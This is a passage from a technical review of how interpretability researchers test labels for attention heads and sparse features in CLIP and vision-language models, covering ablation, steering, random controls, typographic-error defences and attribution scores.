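|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 82.82% | 78.91% | 75.38% |
| CIFAR-100 (the same, 100 classes) | 76.92% | 65.55% | 72.51% |
| Food-101 (dishes) | 86.63% | 67.54% | 81.40% |
| Country-211 (photographs by country) | 20.45% | 7.49% | 16.87% |
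| Oxford-pets (breeds) | 65.79% | 48.48% | 49.81% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that mislead classifiers) | 37.97% | 25.27% | 27.44% |
| ImageNet-R (drawings and other renditions) | 80.56% | 66.32% | 71.73% |

On CIFAR-10, removing the six low-scoring heads lowered accuracy by 7.4 points, almost twice as much as removing the thirteen high-scoring ones. Removing the low-scoring heads also lowered accuracy more per head on Oxford-pets, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. The per-head comparison is rough because losses from several heads don't simply add up, but it's hard to reconcile with the idea that low-scoring heads are unimportant. In two other models, removing the low-scoring group also lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy more, but the difference was less than half a point.

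The results for video retrieval, where the model has to find the video that matches a text, follow the main pattern. On all three datasets, removing high-scoring heads hurt performance more than removing low-scoring or random ones.

These comparisons test whether heads with a consistent list of texts matter more than others, not whether any particular label is correct. A head can matter a great deal even if its label is wrong, as the palm-tree head's might be.

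The more relevant experiment removed only heads with a given label. In ViT-B/16, removing the location heads reduced accuracy on Country-211 from 22.81% to 14.09%, a loss of more than a third of the correct answers. Madasu and colleagues report that removing heads labelled with unrelated concepts had little effect.

This result may be even stronger than it looks, because the location test may have removed only one head. The paper doesn't list the heads removed in this test, but the intact accuracy matches OpenAI's version of the model, and the published list for that version has only one head with a score of 5 and the label "Locations" (two others have the label "Settings"). Removing all ten high-scoring heads reduced accuracy by 12.1 points, to 10.72%. If the location test removed only that one head, the head accounts for 8.7 of those points.

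The matching test for objects is much less convincing. In ViT-B/32, removing the object heads reduced accuracy from 87.6% to 86.02%, while removing the location heads reduced it to 87.02% and removing the colour heads to 87.22%. The number of heads in each group could account for much of the difference between these losses. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 has three object heads, two location heads and one colour head with a score of 5. If those are the heads that were removed, the loss per head is 0.5 points for objects, 0.3 for locations and 0.4 for colours.

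The baselines don't match the rest of the paper either. The object test starts from 87.6% accuracy for ViT-B/32, and its figure gives the dataset as CIFAR-10, but the main table lists the intact accuracy of the two ViT-B/32 models on CIFAR-10 as 75.68% and 72.07%. For ViT-L/14, the test starts from 92.1%, while the main table lists 86.94% and 88.29%. Different prompts or images could explain these differences, but the paper gives no reason. The losses in the object test therefore can't be compared directly with those in the main table.

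### What each kind of removal changes

"Removing a head" also means different things in the two studies. Gandelsman and colleagues replaced only the head's direct effect. Leaving normalisation aside, if $c(I)$ is the head's contribution to image $I$ and $\bar{c}$ is its average over a dataset, the new representation is

$$M'(I)=M(I)-c(I)+\bar{c}$$

Every other component keeps the output it had in the intact model. Madasu and colleagues instead set a head's attention weights to zero, which removed its output during the computation, so later layers received a different input and could respond differently. Their results therefore combine the head's direct effect with its effect through later layers. The latter may include disruption caused by an input unlike anything the model saw in training.

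Replacing a head's output with zero can also give the opposite result from replacing it with the head's average. In this invented example, CLIP chooses "waterbird" if the total is positive and "landbird" if it is negative. The location head adds 3.5 on water and 0.5 on land, so its average is 2.

| Image | Other components | Location head | Intact total | Head replaced by its average | Head replaced by zero |
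|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | −1 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1 | −1 (wrong) |
| Waterbird on land | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 (wrong) | 1 | −1 (wrong) |
| Landbird on water | −3 | 3.5 | 0.5 (wrong) | −1 | −3 |
| Landbird on land | −3 | 0.5 | −2.5 | −1 | −3 |

If a researcher replaces the head's output with its average, the model gets all four images right, as the label "locations" predicts. If they replace it with zero, the model gets both waterbirds wrong, because zeroing also removes the constant part of the head's output that balanced the other components. A researcher who tried only zero might conclude that the head was needed to recognise waterbirds.

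The result also depends on which images are used to calculate the average. If they all showed water, the average would be 3.5 and the model would get both landbirds wrong. The exact procedure in the Waterbirds experiment therefore matters, but it is unclear. The main text describes replacement with the average, but the caption of the appendix table on overall accuracy describes zeroing.

### How redundancy hides a correct label

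Removing a correctly labelled component may have little effect if others do the same job. Suppose two heads both recognise Norwegian landscapes, and for a photo of Norway each adds 0.8 to CLIP's score for "Norway" relative to "Portugal". The other components add −0.3, so the total is 1.3 and CLIP answers correctly. Removing either head alone lowers the total to 0.5, which doesn't change the answer, so testing the heads one at a time would suggest that neither matters. The answer changes only when both are removed and the total falls to −0.3.

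Measuring the total instead of accuracy would reveal the drop from 1.3 to 0.5. Even this may not work if the researcher zeroes a head during the computation, because later heads can compensate for the loss. Replacing only the head's direct effect prevents this compensation, since the other components' outputs stay the same.

Madasu and colleagues think redundancy explains why larger models lose less accuracy, and their lists of heads fit this. In OpenAI's ViT-L/14, nine of the sixteen heads with a score of 5 are location heads, and removing all sixteen reduced accuracy on Country-211 from 31.91% to 23.21%, a relative loss of 27%. Removing ten heads from OpenAI's ViT-B/16, only one of them labelled "Locations", caused a relative loss of 53%. The larger model has four more location heads with a score of 3 and another labelled "Countries". These were not removed and may have supplied the missing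 information.

The same figures could also mean that many of the nine heads are mislabelled and never carried much information about countries. Removing the other location heads as well could distinguish this explanation from redundancy. If redundancy is the reason, accuracy should eventually drop sharply on Country-211 but not on unrelated tasks. Without a test like this, one could defend any label that fails by claiming that other heads are redundant with it.

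When a group of heads is removed together, a few correctly labelled heads can account for the whole effect while the rest contribute nothing, so the Waterbirds result doesn't confirm each hand-written label. Adding heads to the removed group one at a time, in several orders, would show which of them contribute.

### Heads that read letters

The label "letters" is easier to test than "locations", because researchers can add writing to a photograph without changing anything else in it. CLIP is prone to typographic errors, in which its output matches a word written in the image instead of what the image shows. If some heads cause these errors by detecting the word, removing them should fix many of the errors without affecting CLIP's results on ordinary photographs.

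Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) tested this on five OpenCLIP models in *Dyslexify*. They first trained simple classifiers to predict either the object or the added word from the class token at each layer. Information about the object built up gradually, but information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network, where the attention layers added it.

They then looked for the heads responsible. They added text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention went to it. If $A_t(x)$ is the attention that the class token pays to patch $t$ of image $x$, the head's score is

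$$T=\sum_{x}\frac{\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{text}}A_t(x)}{\sum_{t}A_t(x)}$$

The procedure started with the highest-scoring head. It set each head's contribution to the class token to zero and kept the change if accuracy improved on images with misleading words. It stopped when accuracy on ordinary images fell by one percentage point or ten heads in a row brought no improvement. The removed heads made up at most 10.1% of a model's heads.

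Removing these heads raised accuracy on a version of ImageNet-100 with misleading words by up to 22.06%, while accuracy on the ordinary version fell by less than 1%. Some of this gain is expected, because Hufe and colleagues chose the heads for their effect on training images of the same kind. The results on other datasets are better evidence. Accuracy improved on every typographic dataset they tried, including photographs of real objects with writing on them. On standard datasets, it mostly stayed within one point of the original, though ViT-L lost 1.74 points on aircraft and 1.17 on food.

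They also shifted these heads' attention gradually instead of removing the heads. The more attention they moved from the image patches to the class token itself, the less often the written word determined the answer. Moving it back made these errors more frequent. A graded effect in both directions is stronger evidence than a single removal, because general damage to the model would be unlikely to produce it.

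But attention shows only where a head gets its information, not which information it passes on. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, raise this objection and offer a defence that looks at the content of each head's output. They learn sparse features separately for every head in the last fifth of the network and score the features in two ways:

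- **Clarity** is Dreyer and colleagues' measure of how similar a feature's top images are. Features for writing score low, because a book cover and a shop sign have little in common except their text.
- **Text attribution** is the share of a feature's activation that comes from patches with writing, measured on images with added text.

A head's score is the average over its features. Choosing heads by clarity requires only a collection of images, without class labels or text descriptions. Liu and colleagues then move all of the class token's attention in the selected heads from the patches to the class token itself. The table shows average accuracy over five CLIP models.

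| How the heads were chosen | Ordinary ImageNet-100 | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% |
| Clarity | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% |
| Text attribution | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% |

The last three datasets contain misleading words, many of them on notes stuck to everyday objects. The largest gain was 46.9 points, for ViT-H on Disentangling, which has only 171 images. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads produced gains far less reliably and usually reduced accuracy more on ordinary images.

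Choosing heads by clarity lowered the largest model's score on ordinary images by 3.3 points, a large drop that the averages don't show. A variant that intervenes only when a head's output is unusually strong reduced the drop to 0.4 points and kept most of the protection.

The method works well as a defence. To examine separately whether "letters" is the right label for the heads, Liu and colleagues replaced the added words with scrambled characters. The ranking of the heads by text attribution hardly changed in ViT-B (rank correlation 0.98) and changed moderately in ViT-H (0.79). The heads therefore respond to the look of writing, whether or not it forms a word, so "writing" would be a more accurate label than "words".

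In ViT-B, even the label "writing" may be too specific. Liu and colleagues removed heads one at a time and checked how well different rankings of the heads predicted the improvement. Rankings based on added words correlated with the measured effects at 0.57, but rankings based on a solid or blank border reached about 0.55, so some of the heads that matter in this model may attend to borders. In ViT-H, the correlations were 0.35 for words and at most 0.175 for additions without writing, so the effect in that model is specific to writing.

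TEXTSPAN can miss such heads. Liu and colleagues selected head 13 in layer 23 of ViT-L/14, apparently in the same model that Gandelsman and colleagues labelled. Two of its features get over 90% of their attribution from patches with writing. Yet TEXTSPAN's top five texts for this head mention a museum, a digital collage, a dramatic portrait, magazine clippings and documentary photography. The candidate pool had many sentences about letters, so a lack of suitable descriptions doesn't explain the result. The head may pass on what the words mean. If an image contains the word "pizza", the head would then push the representation towards pizza rather than "a photo with the letter P", so its output would vary with the subject of the writing. In that case, the label "writing" could correctly describe the head's input but not its output.

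The defence studies also don't test the label's most direct prediction, that removing the heads should make CLIP worse at reading. Liu and colleagues found that the modified models chose the misleading word less often, which gives this prediction some support. But they didn't test tasks where reading is the goal, such as recognising a street sign, and they expect the modified models to do worse on these.

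Liu and colleagues also tried the method on the image encoders of three families of models that answer questions about images. Accuracy on images with misleading words rose by 1.1 to 2.4 points in Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL, but in one Gemma model, removing a random set of heads worked about as well except on the hardest images. In InternVL3.5, removing the selected heads made almost no difference, even though one of their features responds clearly to typewriter keys, engraved bottles and stamped metal. The label seems right about what activates that feature, but the model's answers don't depend on the removed heads. Other heads may supply the same information. The selection was also unstable in this model, since a second training run picked a largely different set of heads in the deepest layer.

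## Control comparisons that ablation and steering tests need

A wrong label can pass an intervention test if intervening on other heads would have the same effect, so the test needs to include other heads too. In one of the Gemma models that Liu, Ye and colleagues tested, removing random heads protected against misleading words about as well on most images as removing heads that respond to writing. Without that comparison, the improvement would have looked like evidence for the label "writing".

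### Gaze heads and visual retrieval heads

Some labels name a role instead of a visual concept. Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, studied Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images and whose language model has 1,152 attention heads. They showed it six-panel comic strips and asked about each panel in turn. If $A_{k,k}$ is the attention a head pays to panel $k$ when the question is about panel $k$, the head's gaze score is

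$$\text{GazeScore}=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6}A_{k,k}$$

One study called the 100 highest-scoring heads "gaze heads" because their attention follows the part of the image that the model is describing. To test this label, the researchers forced these heads to attend to one panel of a six-panel strip and asked a question about the whole strip. A language model judged that the answer described the chosen panel 83.1% of the time. When the researchers did the same to 100 other heads from layers 20 to 35, the figure was 14.6%, close to the 16.7% expected by guessing.

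The size of this gap depends partly on how Gandikota and Bau set up the comparison. They counted an answer as a miss if it was almost identical to the model's answer without steering, so heads that changed nothing could score below the guessing rate. When they instead drew the control heads from those with below-median gaze scores, the control figure rose to 38.6%. Two sets of 100 heads chosen with other researchers' measures of attention to images reached 69.0% and 60.2%, although they shared only 43 and 26 heads with the gaze heads.

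In *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads that find the object a text refers to. They asked eleven models for the coordinates of a box around the object, and scored each head by its attention to the image tokens inside the correct box while the model was writing its answer. Blocking the 20 highest-scoring "visual retrieval heads" reduced accuracy by up to 80 percentage points, while blocking 20 random heads had little effect. With the retrieval heads blocked, the models still wrote well-formed boxes but put them in the wrong places, which is some evidence against general damage.

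Steering and ablation tests measure different properties. Attention heads are steerable if redirecting their attention redirects the answer, and necessary if the model does worse when their attention to the image is blocked. A model may not normally rely on the heads that can steer its answers, and it may need a set of heads that is too weak to redirect the answer alone.

### Twelve ways to find the heads

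Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, applied both kinds of test to the same sets of heads in Qwen3-VL-8B. They started from a general form of the two scores:

$$\text{score}(h)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{i\in Q}a_h(i,T)$$

Here $Q$ is the set of token positions whose attention the researcher reads, and $a_h(i,T)$ is the total attention that head $h$ pays from token $i$ to the image tokens in the target region $T$. The researcher then averages this score over many examples. They varied three choices in this score:

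- The question either gives a position ("What is happening in the third panel from the left?") or describes an object ("Find the truck.").
- The attention comes from the last token of the prompt, the tokens of the question or the tokens of the answer.
- The images are strips of comic panels or strips of ordinary photographs.

This gives $2\times3\times2=12$ settings, and the 100 highest-scoring heads in each setting form a set. The gaze heads correspond to position questions and the last token. The visual retrieval heads correspond to object questions and, in the version Park and colleagues prefer, the answer tokens.

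| What changes between two settings | Heads shared by the two top-100 sets |
|---|---|
| Nothing (two random halves of the same data) | 96–99 |
| Images | median 84 (range 78–91) |
| Type of question | median 55 (range 35–79) |
| Token positions read | median 49 (range 36–79) |

Two random sets of 100 heads would share about nine, so the heads selected under these settings are related. But changing only the token positions replaces about half of the set, far more than sampling error would. Whether a head counts as a "gaze head" can therefore depend on the choice of token positions, which the name doesn't indicate.

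### Scores for steering and masking

For the steering test, Kadir and Sonntag arranged four photographs in a two-by-two grid and asked a question with four lettered answers, one for each photograph. To steer a set of heads $S$ towards region $r$, they changed the heads' raw attention scores $z_{ij}$, which the model later converts into weights that add up to one:

$$\tilde{z}_{ij}=\begin{cases}z_{ij}+\beta & \text{if image token } j \text{ is in } r\\ z_{ij}-\beta & \text{if image token } j \text{ is outside } r\end{cases}$$

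They used $\beta=10{,}000$, the default in the gaze-head code. The Contrastive Evidence-Region Steering score (CERS) compares steering towards the correct answer's region, $\rho(c)$, with steering towards a wrong answer's region, $\rho(d)$:

$$\text{CERS}(S)=\mathbb{E}\Big[P\big(c\mid S\to\rho(c)\big)-P\big(c\mid S\to\rho(d)\big)\Big]$$

$P(c)$ is the model's probability for the correct letter. If it is 0.7 when the heads attend to the correct photograph and 0.2 when they attend to a wrong one, the score is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. If the model already prefers the correct letter without steering, that preference raises both probabilities equally and cancels out.

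For the masking test, they stopped the heads from attending to any part of the image. The model had to choose which of four things a single photograph showed. With $\Delta P(c)$ for the drop in the correct letter's probability after masking, the Necessity Contrast Score (NCS) is

$$\text{NCS}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta P(c)\mid\text{matched image}\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta P(c)\mid\text{mismatched image}\big]$$

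A matched image shows the correct answer, and a mismatched image shows none of the four answer options. The subtraction was meant to remove the effect of general damage, but on mismatched images the correct letter's probability was already down to 0.217, about what guessing would give. Kadir and Sonntag acknowledge that the subtraction can't cancel general damage, so they also masked sets chosen to cause it, including whole layers and 400 random heads. None of these sets scored above 0.025.

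### Comparison with matched random controls

For each discovered set, Kadir and Sonntag drew random sets with the same number of heads in every layer, leaving out the heads of the discovered set. If $b$ of $R$ controls score at least as high as the discovered set, its rank p-value is

$$p=\frac{b+1}{R+1}$$

With 20 controls, $p$ can't fall below $1/21\approx0.048$, however large the effect is. That is too high when 12 sets are tested, because the chance that at least one passes by luck grows with the number of tests. The two most promising sets were therefore compared with 250 controls, which lowers the minimum to $1/251\approx0.004$. Multiplying this by 12 to correct for the number of tests gives 0.048, just under the usual limit of 0.05.

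The table shows the settings closest to the two original papers.

| Question, token positions and images | CERS | Mean CERS of controls | p (steering) | NCS | p (masking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position, last token, comics | −0.003 | −0.039 | 0.43 | −0.009 | 1.00 |
| Position, last token, photographs | 0.159 | 0.092 | 0.38 | −0.002 | 0.86 |
| Object, answer tokens, comics | 0.078 | 0.173 | 0.62 | 0.030 | 0.048 |
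| Object, answer tokens, photographs | 0.102 | 0.084 | 0.43 | 0.010 | 0.095 |
| Object, question tokens, comics | 0.173 | −0.086 | 0.14 | 0.116 | 0.004 |
| Object, question tokens, photographs | 0.148 | 0.147 | 0.43 | 0.126 | 0.004 |

None of the 12 discovered sets of heads steered significantly better than its random controls. Individual control sets scored from −0.34 to +0.84, even though each had the same number of heads in each layer as the discovered set it was matched to. Whether a discovered set with a score of 0.15 looks effective therefore depends on which random set it is compared with. Kadir and Sonntag report that both original papers compared their heads with a single random draw.

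The strength of the steering may explain why random heads do so well. Adding 10,000 to the raw scores of one region gives that region practically all of a head's attention, including the part that normally goes to text. Even a head that usually ignores images then passes on information from the chosen region. With $\beta=3$, the region's weight is only multiplied by about 20 before rescaling, so heads that ignore images change much less. In a small pilot at that strength, the two sets of heads found with object questions and question tokens scored 0.869 and 0.789, above all five of their controls. The comics version of the gaze heads also beat its controls (0.308 against an average of −0.134), but the photograph version didn't. Five controls can't give a p-value below 1/6, so this is only tentative evidence that weaker steering would be a better test.

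The masking results are much clearer. The sets found with object questions and question tokens scored 17 and 19 standard deviations above their 250 controls. These scores are so large mainly because the controls hardly varied. Masking either set lowered the correct letter's probability from 0.995 to about 0.88, so the model usually still got the answer right. The heads are "necessary" only in the sense that they contribute to the answer.

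Heavy attention to images doesn't explain this effect, since masking the 100 heads that attend most to images gave a score of −0.002. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* likewise reports that removing the language-model heads with the most attention weight didn't necessarily do the most harm.

Kadir and Sonntag also tested the label "visual retrieval" more directly. They hid one photograph in a grid from the heads, and compared the effect of hiding the photograph the question asked about with that of hiding another. The eight sets of heads found from question or answer tokens scored between 0.18 and 0.38, out of a possible 0.716. The four last-token sets scored at most 0.007. One of these scored 0.004 and still beat all 100 of its controls, because the controls scored even closer to zero. A small p-value is therefore not enough without a meaningful effect size.

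### What this means for the two names

The results support the claim that the model uses visual retrieval heads to read the relevant part of an image, but they don't settle which heads count as visual retrieval heads. Park and colleagues found that scoring attention from the answer identified more important heads than scoring it from the prompt, whereas the masking test in the table favours the question tokens. The difference may come from the tasks, since a model that writes box coordinates can use the image while writing, but the answer in the masking test is a single letter. When Kadir and Sonntag masked their strongest set of heads only at the last position, just before that letter, the score was zero. Masking the set only at the question and the answer options had the full effect.

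For gaze heads, 83.1% against one random draw therefore isn't enough to show that these heads are special. But Kadir and Sonntag's near-zero score for the comics version doesn't refute the original result, because they didn't repeat the original experiment with more draws. They used grids instead of strips and lettered answers instead of free descriptions. Some of their own comparisons, including those on five further models, also use only one random draw per set.

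*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026) doesn't discuss this criticism, but it uses a more demanding test of gaze heads. The model sees a strip of panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and has to name the letter in a given shape. The researchers run the model on two different strips and copy a head's query vector, which determines where the head attends, from the first run into the second. If the head works as claimed, the model should give a specific wrong answer, the letter in the second strip that is in the same position as the panel the head attended to in the first. General damage to the model would rarely produce that exact letter.

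Copying the queries of 32 selected heads made the model give the predicted letter in 74.0% of cases, while copying those of random heads from the same layers never did. Gandikota and colleagues selected the 32 heads on one set of examples and reported the result on 500 others. Of these heads, 23 were among the original 100 gaze heads, and copying the queries of all 100 produced the predicted letter in 64.2% of cases. This is good evidence that many gaze heads read from the place they attend to, at least in this artificial task.

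The follow-up also suggests why gaze heads look unnecessary in the masking test. When Gandikota and colleagues stopped the 32 heads from attending to the image, the model still answered correctly in 88.2% of cases, because earlier tokens already contained information about the letter. When they also blocked the route through those tokens, only 2.6% of the answers remained correct.

### Mistakes in the ablation itself

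Even perfect controls don't help if the code removes the wrong thing. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found such an error in existing code for GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 heads in each of its 12 layers. A layer puts the outputs $z_1,\dots,z_{12}$ of its heads side by side and multiplies them by a matrix:

$$\text{output}=W_O\begin{bmatrix}z_1\\ \vdots\\ z_{12}\end{bmatrix}$$

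Removing head 3 means setting $z_3$ to zero before the matrix multiplication. The faulty code set the third of the output's twelve equal slices to zero. By then the matrix had mixed all the heads, so the code deleted a piece of every head's contribution and left most of head 3's in place. This mistake is easy to make because a hook, the code that changes a model's activations, is simple to attach to the output of the whole attention block. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured with the faulty and correct code had a correlation of only 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads had none in common.

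The choice of performance measure can also hide an ablation's effect. GPT-2 small got 0% on simple addition, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. Because of this floor effect, a tester who used addition as the unrelated task would wrongly conclude that the ablation was selective. On a copying task, accuracy was 99.5%, and removing a head could make the model much less confident without changing its answers. Huang therefore measured the log probability of the correct answer, which can change in both situations.

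With this measure, Huang picked the five most important heads on half of the copying examples and tested them on the other half. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, multiplying the probability by about 0.66. The average drop was 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 draws of either kind matched the drop from the selected heads.

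But the heads' effect wasn't clearly specific to copying. Their effect on copying exceeded their effect on addition by 0.139, with a p-value of 0.078 against random heads. A larger rerun that Huang had committed to in advance gave a difference of 0.056 and a p-value of 0.274. Someone who had labelled these heads "copying heads" could have cited the comparison on copying alone as strong confirmation. Huang tested only GPT-2 small and DistilGPT2, a smaller relative on which the specificity result did hold up. Neither model processes images. The coding error could also occur in vision transformers, because they combine their heads in the same way, but the numbers may differ.

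### When removing a head improves the model

Removing attention heads can improve a model even when no one has labelled them. This matters for the Waterbirds result, where CLIP did better without its location heads. Part of that result's appeal is that damage usually makes models worse, so a rise in accuracy after ablation can look more convincing than a fall. In *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) improved CLIP models by removing heads they had not labelled. They suppressed each of the 144 heads in a Chinese version of CLIP, one at a time, and measured how well the model found the image that matched a text. Average recall, the share of searches that returned the right image near the top, rose from 79.9% for the intact model to 81.1% without the most harmful head.

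Some of this gain may be luck, because it is the best of 144 results on the same images. When Lin and colleagues removed all the heads whose individual removal had helped, recall rose by 2.6 points on the images used for selection and 1.5 points on a separate test set, so part of the improvement carried over to new images.

In another experiment, a search algorithm chose which heads to remove from an English-language CLIP. Retrieval then improved in all nine categories of natural images tested. If someone had labelled the removed heads "misleading backgrounds" and tested only one of these categories, the result would have seemed to support the label. An improvement is evidence for a label only if it is larger than the improvement from removing other heads, and if it appears where the label implies the head does harm but not everywhere else.

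### A test for the label of one head

Head 11 in layer 21 of OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14, labelled "Geo-locations", can serve as an example. The following test concerns the use claim, that CLIP's answers depend on location through this head:

1. Choose the tasks in advance. Naming the country where someone took a photograph requires location, while naming a pet's breed, a car's colour or a handwritten digit doesn't. Recognising dishes would be a poor unrelated task, because dishes differ between countries. Use images that played no part in choosing the label.
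2. Replace the head's direct effect with its average over a varied set of photographs. Check that every other contribution stays the same, and that restoring the head's output also restores the original representation.
3. For each image, measure the margin, which is the similarity to the correct text minus the similarity to the best wrong one. Divide the average drop on each task by the standard deviation of the intact model's margins, so that the tasks are comparable.
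4. Calculate the head's selectivity, the drop on the country task minus the average drop on the three unrelated tasks.
5. Do the same for control heads and calculate $p=(b+1)/(R+1)$.

A test of a single head that draws controls only from the same layer has 15 of them, so its p-value can't fall below $1/16\approx0.06$. Using the last four layers gives 63 controls. If nine of these are also labeled "Locations", it makes sense to leave them out, because a strong effect from another location head wouldn't count against the label. The remaining 54 allow a p-value as low as $1/55\approx0.018$. The tester should also report the head's rank within its own layer, since heads in different layers may differ in strength.

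These are three possible results, with invented numbers:

| Result for head 11 | Country | Pet breed | Car colour | Digit | Selectivity | Controls at least as high | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective effect | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0 of 54 | 0.018 |
| General damage | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 12 of 54 | 0.24 |
| No effect | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 25 of 54 | 0.47 |

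On the country task alone, a selective effect would look identical to general damage, which counts against the label. If there is no effect, the tester should also remove a group of location heads together, in case they are redundant. In layer 21, five heads have at least two place names among their top five texts. The other 11 heads can form 462 sets of five, enough for 250 matched random draws, although these sets overlap a lot. If the group's selectivity is also no higher than that of its controls, redundancy within the group can't explain the failure.

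A selective effect still fits rival labels such as "vegetation" or "lettering". To test these, the tester can repeat the country task on photographs without plants or writing. They can also borrow the idea behind the copying experiment and replace the head's output for a photograph $I$ from Norway with its output for a photograph $J$ from Portugal:

$$M'(I)=M(I)-c(I)+c(J)$$

If the label is right, the new representation should move specifically towards "Portugal", and it should move further than it does when the tester swaps a control head's output. The image $J$ should contain no writing or distinctive plants, because the swap would transfer those too.

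The tester should write down in advance which results would refute the label, and use enough images to detect an effect of the size they care about. The claim that CLIP uses the head or the group as labeled fails if neither is more selective than its controls. The label "Geo-locations" also fails, even with a p-value of 0.018, if the effect disappears in photographs that have no plants or writing but that CLIP can still place in the right country.

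## Linking a labelled component to a particular prediction

Testing head 11 on many photographs can show that CLIP uses it to recognise countries, but not whether the head influenced CLIP's answer for one particular photograph. The same is true of sparse features. If a feature correctly labelled "grass" is active on a photograph of a dog in a park, it may have brought the image closer to the text "dog", moved it further away or made no difference.

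Strong activation also doesn't show that a component contributed to a prediction. In tests of two large CLIP models, Dreyer and colleagues found signs that some features were highly active on an image without making it more similar to the name of its class. To measure how much each feature contributed, they calculated attribution scores for the autoencoder described earlier, which represents an image with at most 64 of its 30,000 features.

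### The Logit Lens

A common shortcut is the Logit Lens, which treats a feature as if it were the whole image. One takes the feature's direction $\mathbf{v}_j$ and puts it through CLIP's final normalisation and projection with no other feature active. This gives a vector $\mathbf{u}_j$ in the space that images and texts share. The feature's score for a text $t$ is the cosine between the two:

$$\text{LogitLens}_j(t)=\cos(\mathbf{u}_j,\,t)$$

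Discover-then-Name chooses its labels by almost the same calculation as the Logit Lens score, so a feature's score for a text adds little information to a label chosen that way. The score also doesn't depend on the image. For example, the "grass" feature has the same score for "dog" whether the photograph shows a lawn, where the feature is strongly active, or a desert, where it is inactive.

### Activation times gradient

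The attribution score is different for every image. If $y(I,t)$ is the similarity of image $I$ and text $t$, the score estimates how much the similarity would fall if the feature's activation $a_j$ were zero:

$$R_j(I,t)=y(I,t)-y(I,t)\big|_{a_j=0}\;\approx\;a_j\,\frac{\partial y(I,t)}{\partial a_j}$$

The derivative, or gradient, is the rate at which the similarity changes as the activation changes. The approximation assumes that this rate stays the same as the activation falls to zero. It saves a lot of work because a single calculation gives the gradients for all the features.

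Dreyer and colleagues also worked out how this score relates to the Logit Lens. Write $\mathbf{z}$ for the image's final representation and $\mu$ for the average of a vector's elements. If one ignores a constant that the normalisation step adds, then

$$R_j(I,t)\approx g_j(I)\,\big[\text{LogitLens}_j(t)-y(I,t)\,\cos(\mathbf{u}_j,\mathbf{z})\big]$$

$$g_j(I)=a_j\,\frac{\|\mathbf{v}_j-\mu(\mathbf{v}_j)\|}{\|\mathbf{x}-\mu(\mathbf{x})\|}\cdot\frac{\|\mathbf{u}_j\|}{\|\mathbf{z}\|}$$

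The factor $g_j(I)$ is the feature's strength relative to everything else in the image's representation. A feature that points directly at the text still gets a score near zero if it is barely active.

The formula subtracts a term to correct for what the image already contains. Cosine similarity depends only on a vector's direction, so a feature that points the same way as the rest of the image makes the vector longer without bringing it closer to the text. The correction is large when the image is already similar to the text and the feature points the same way as the image.

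An invented example in two dimensions shows how the two scores can disagree. The text "dog" points along the first axis. The photograph activates a "dog" feature with strength 3, which points along the same axis, and a "grass" feature with strength 2, whose cosine with the text is 0.2. Ignoring normalisation, the image vector is (3.4, 1.96), and its cosine with "dog" is 0.87. The "grass" feature lowers this similarity by 0.13, because without it the image vector would point along the first axis and the cosine would be 1. Yet the feature's Logit Lens score is positive, which suggests that it raised the similarity.

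The attribution formula gives the correct sign. The cosine between the "grass" feature and the image is 0.66, so the bracketed term is $0.2-0.87\times0.66=-0.37$. Multiplying by the relative strength, $2/3.92=0.51$, gives −0.19. The error arises because removing a strong feature changes the image's direction a lot, so the gradient doesn't stay constant.

Each score concerns the similarity to a single text. As with head 11, the feature's effect on a choice between two texts depends only on the difference between its attribution scores for them. When the image is about equally similar to both texts, the correction nearly cancels, and this difference depends mostly on the feature's strength and the difference between its two Logit Lens scores.

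### Deletion and insertion tests

Dreyer and colleagues checked the attribution scores by using them to rank an image's features and then setting the ten highest-ranked ones to zero, one after another. A better ranking should make the image's similarity to its class name fall faster. They did this for 50 images from each of 100 ImageNet classes, using CLIP's ViT-L/14. In a second version, they ranked features by their average score over the class instead of their score on the individual image. The insertion test starts with all the features at zero and restores them in order of rank, so a good ranking should make the similarity rise quickly.

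Each result is the area under the curve of similarity (in percent) against the number of features changed. Lower values are better for deletion and higher values for insertion. The table shows four of the six methods. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over several activation levels between zero and the actual value.

| Ranking method | Deletion, ranked by image | Deletion, ranked by class average | Insertion, ranked by image |
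|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 16.85 | 17.74 | 23.14 |
| Logit Lens | 20.02 | 20.02 | 29.22 |
| Activation alone | 21.47 | 19.20 | 19.55 |
| Random order of active features | 25.74 | 25.33 | 9.96 |

Dreyer and colleagues conclude that activation times gradient was the best of the six methods overall. In image-by-image deletion, though, its lead over integrated gradients and a simpler score that multiplies activation by the Logit Lens was negligible at most, with all three areas between 16.60 and 16.85. How strongly a feature activates therefore seems to matter much more than the correction term for explaining which features support a similarity score.

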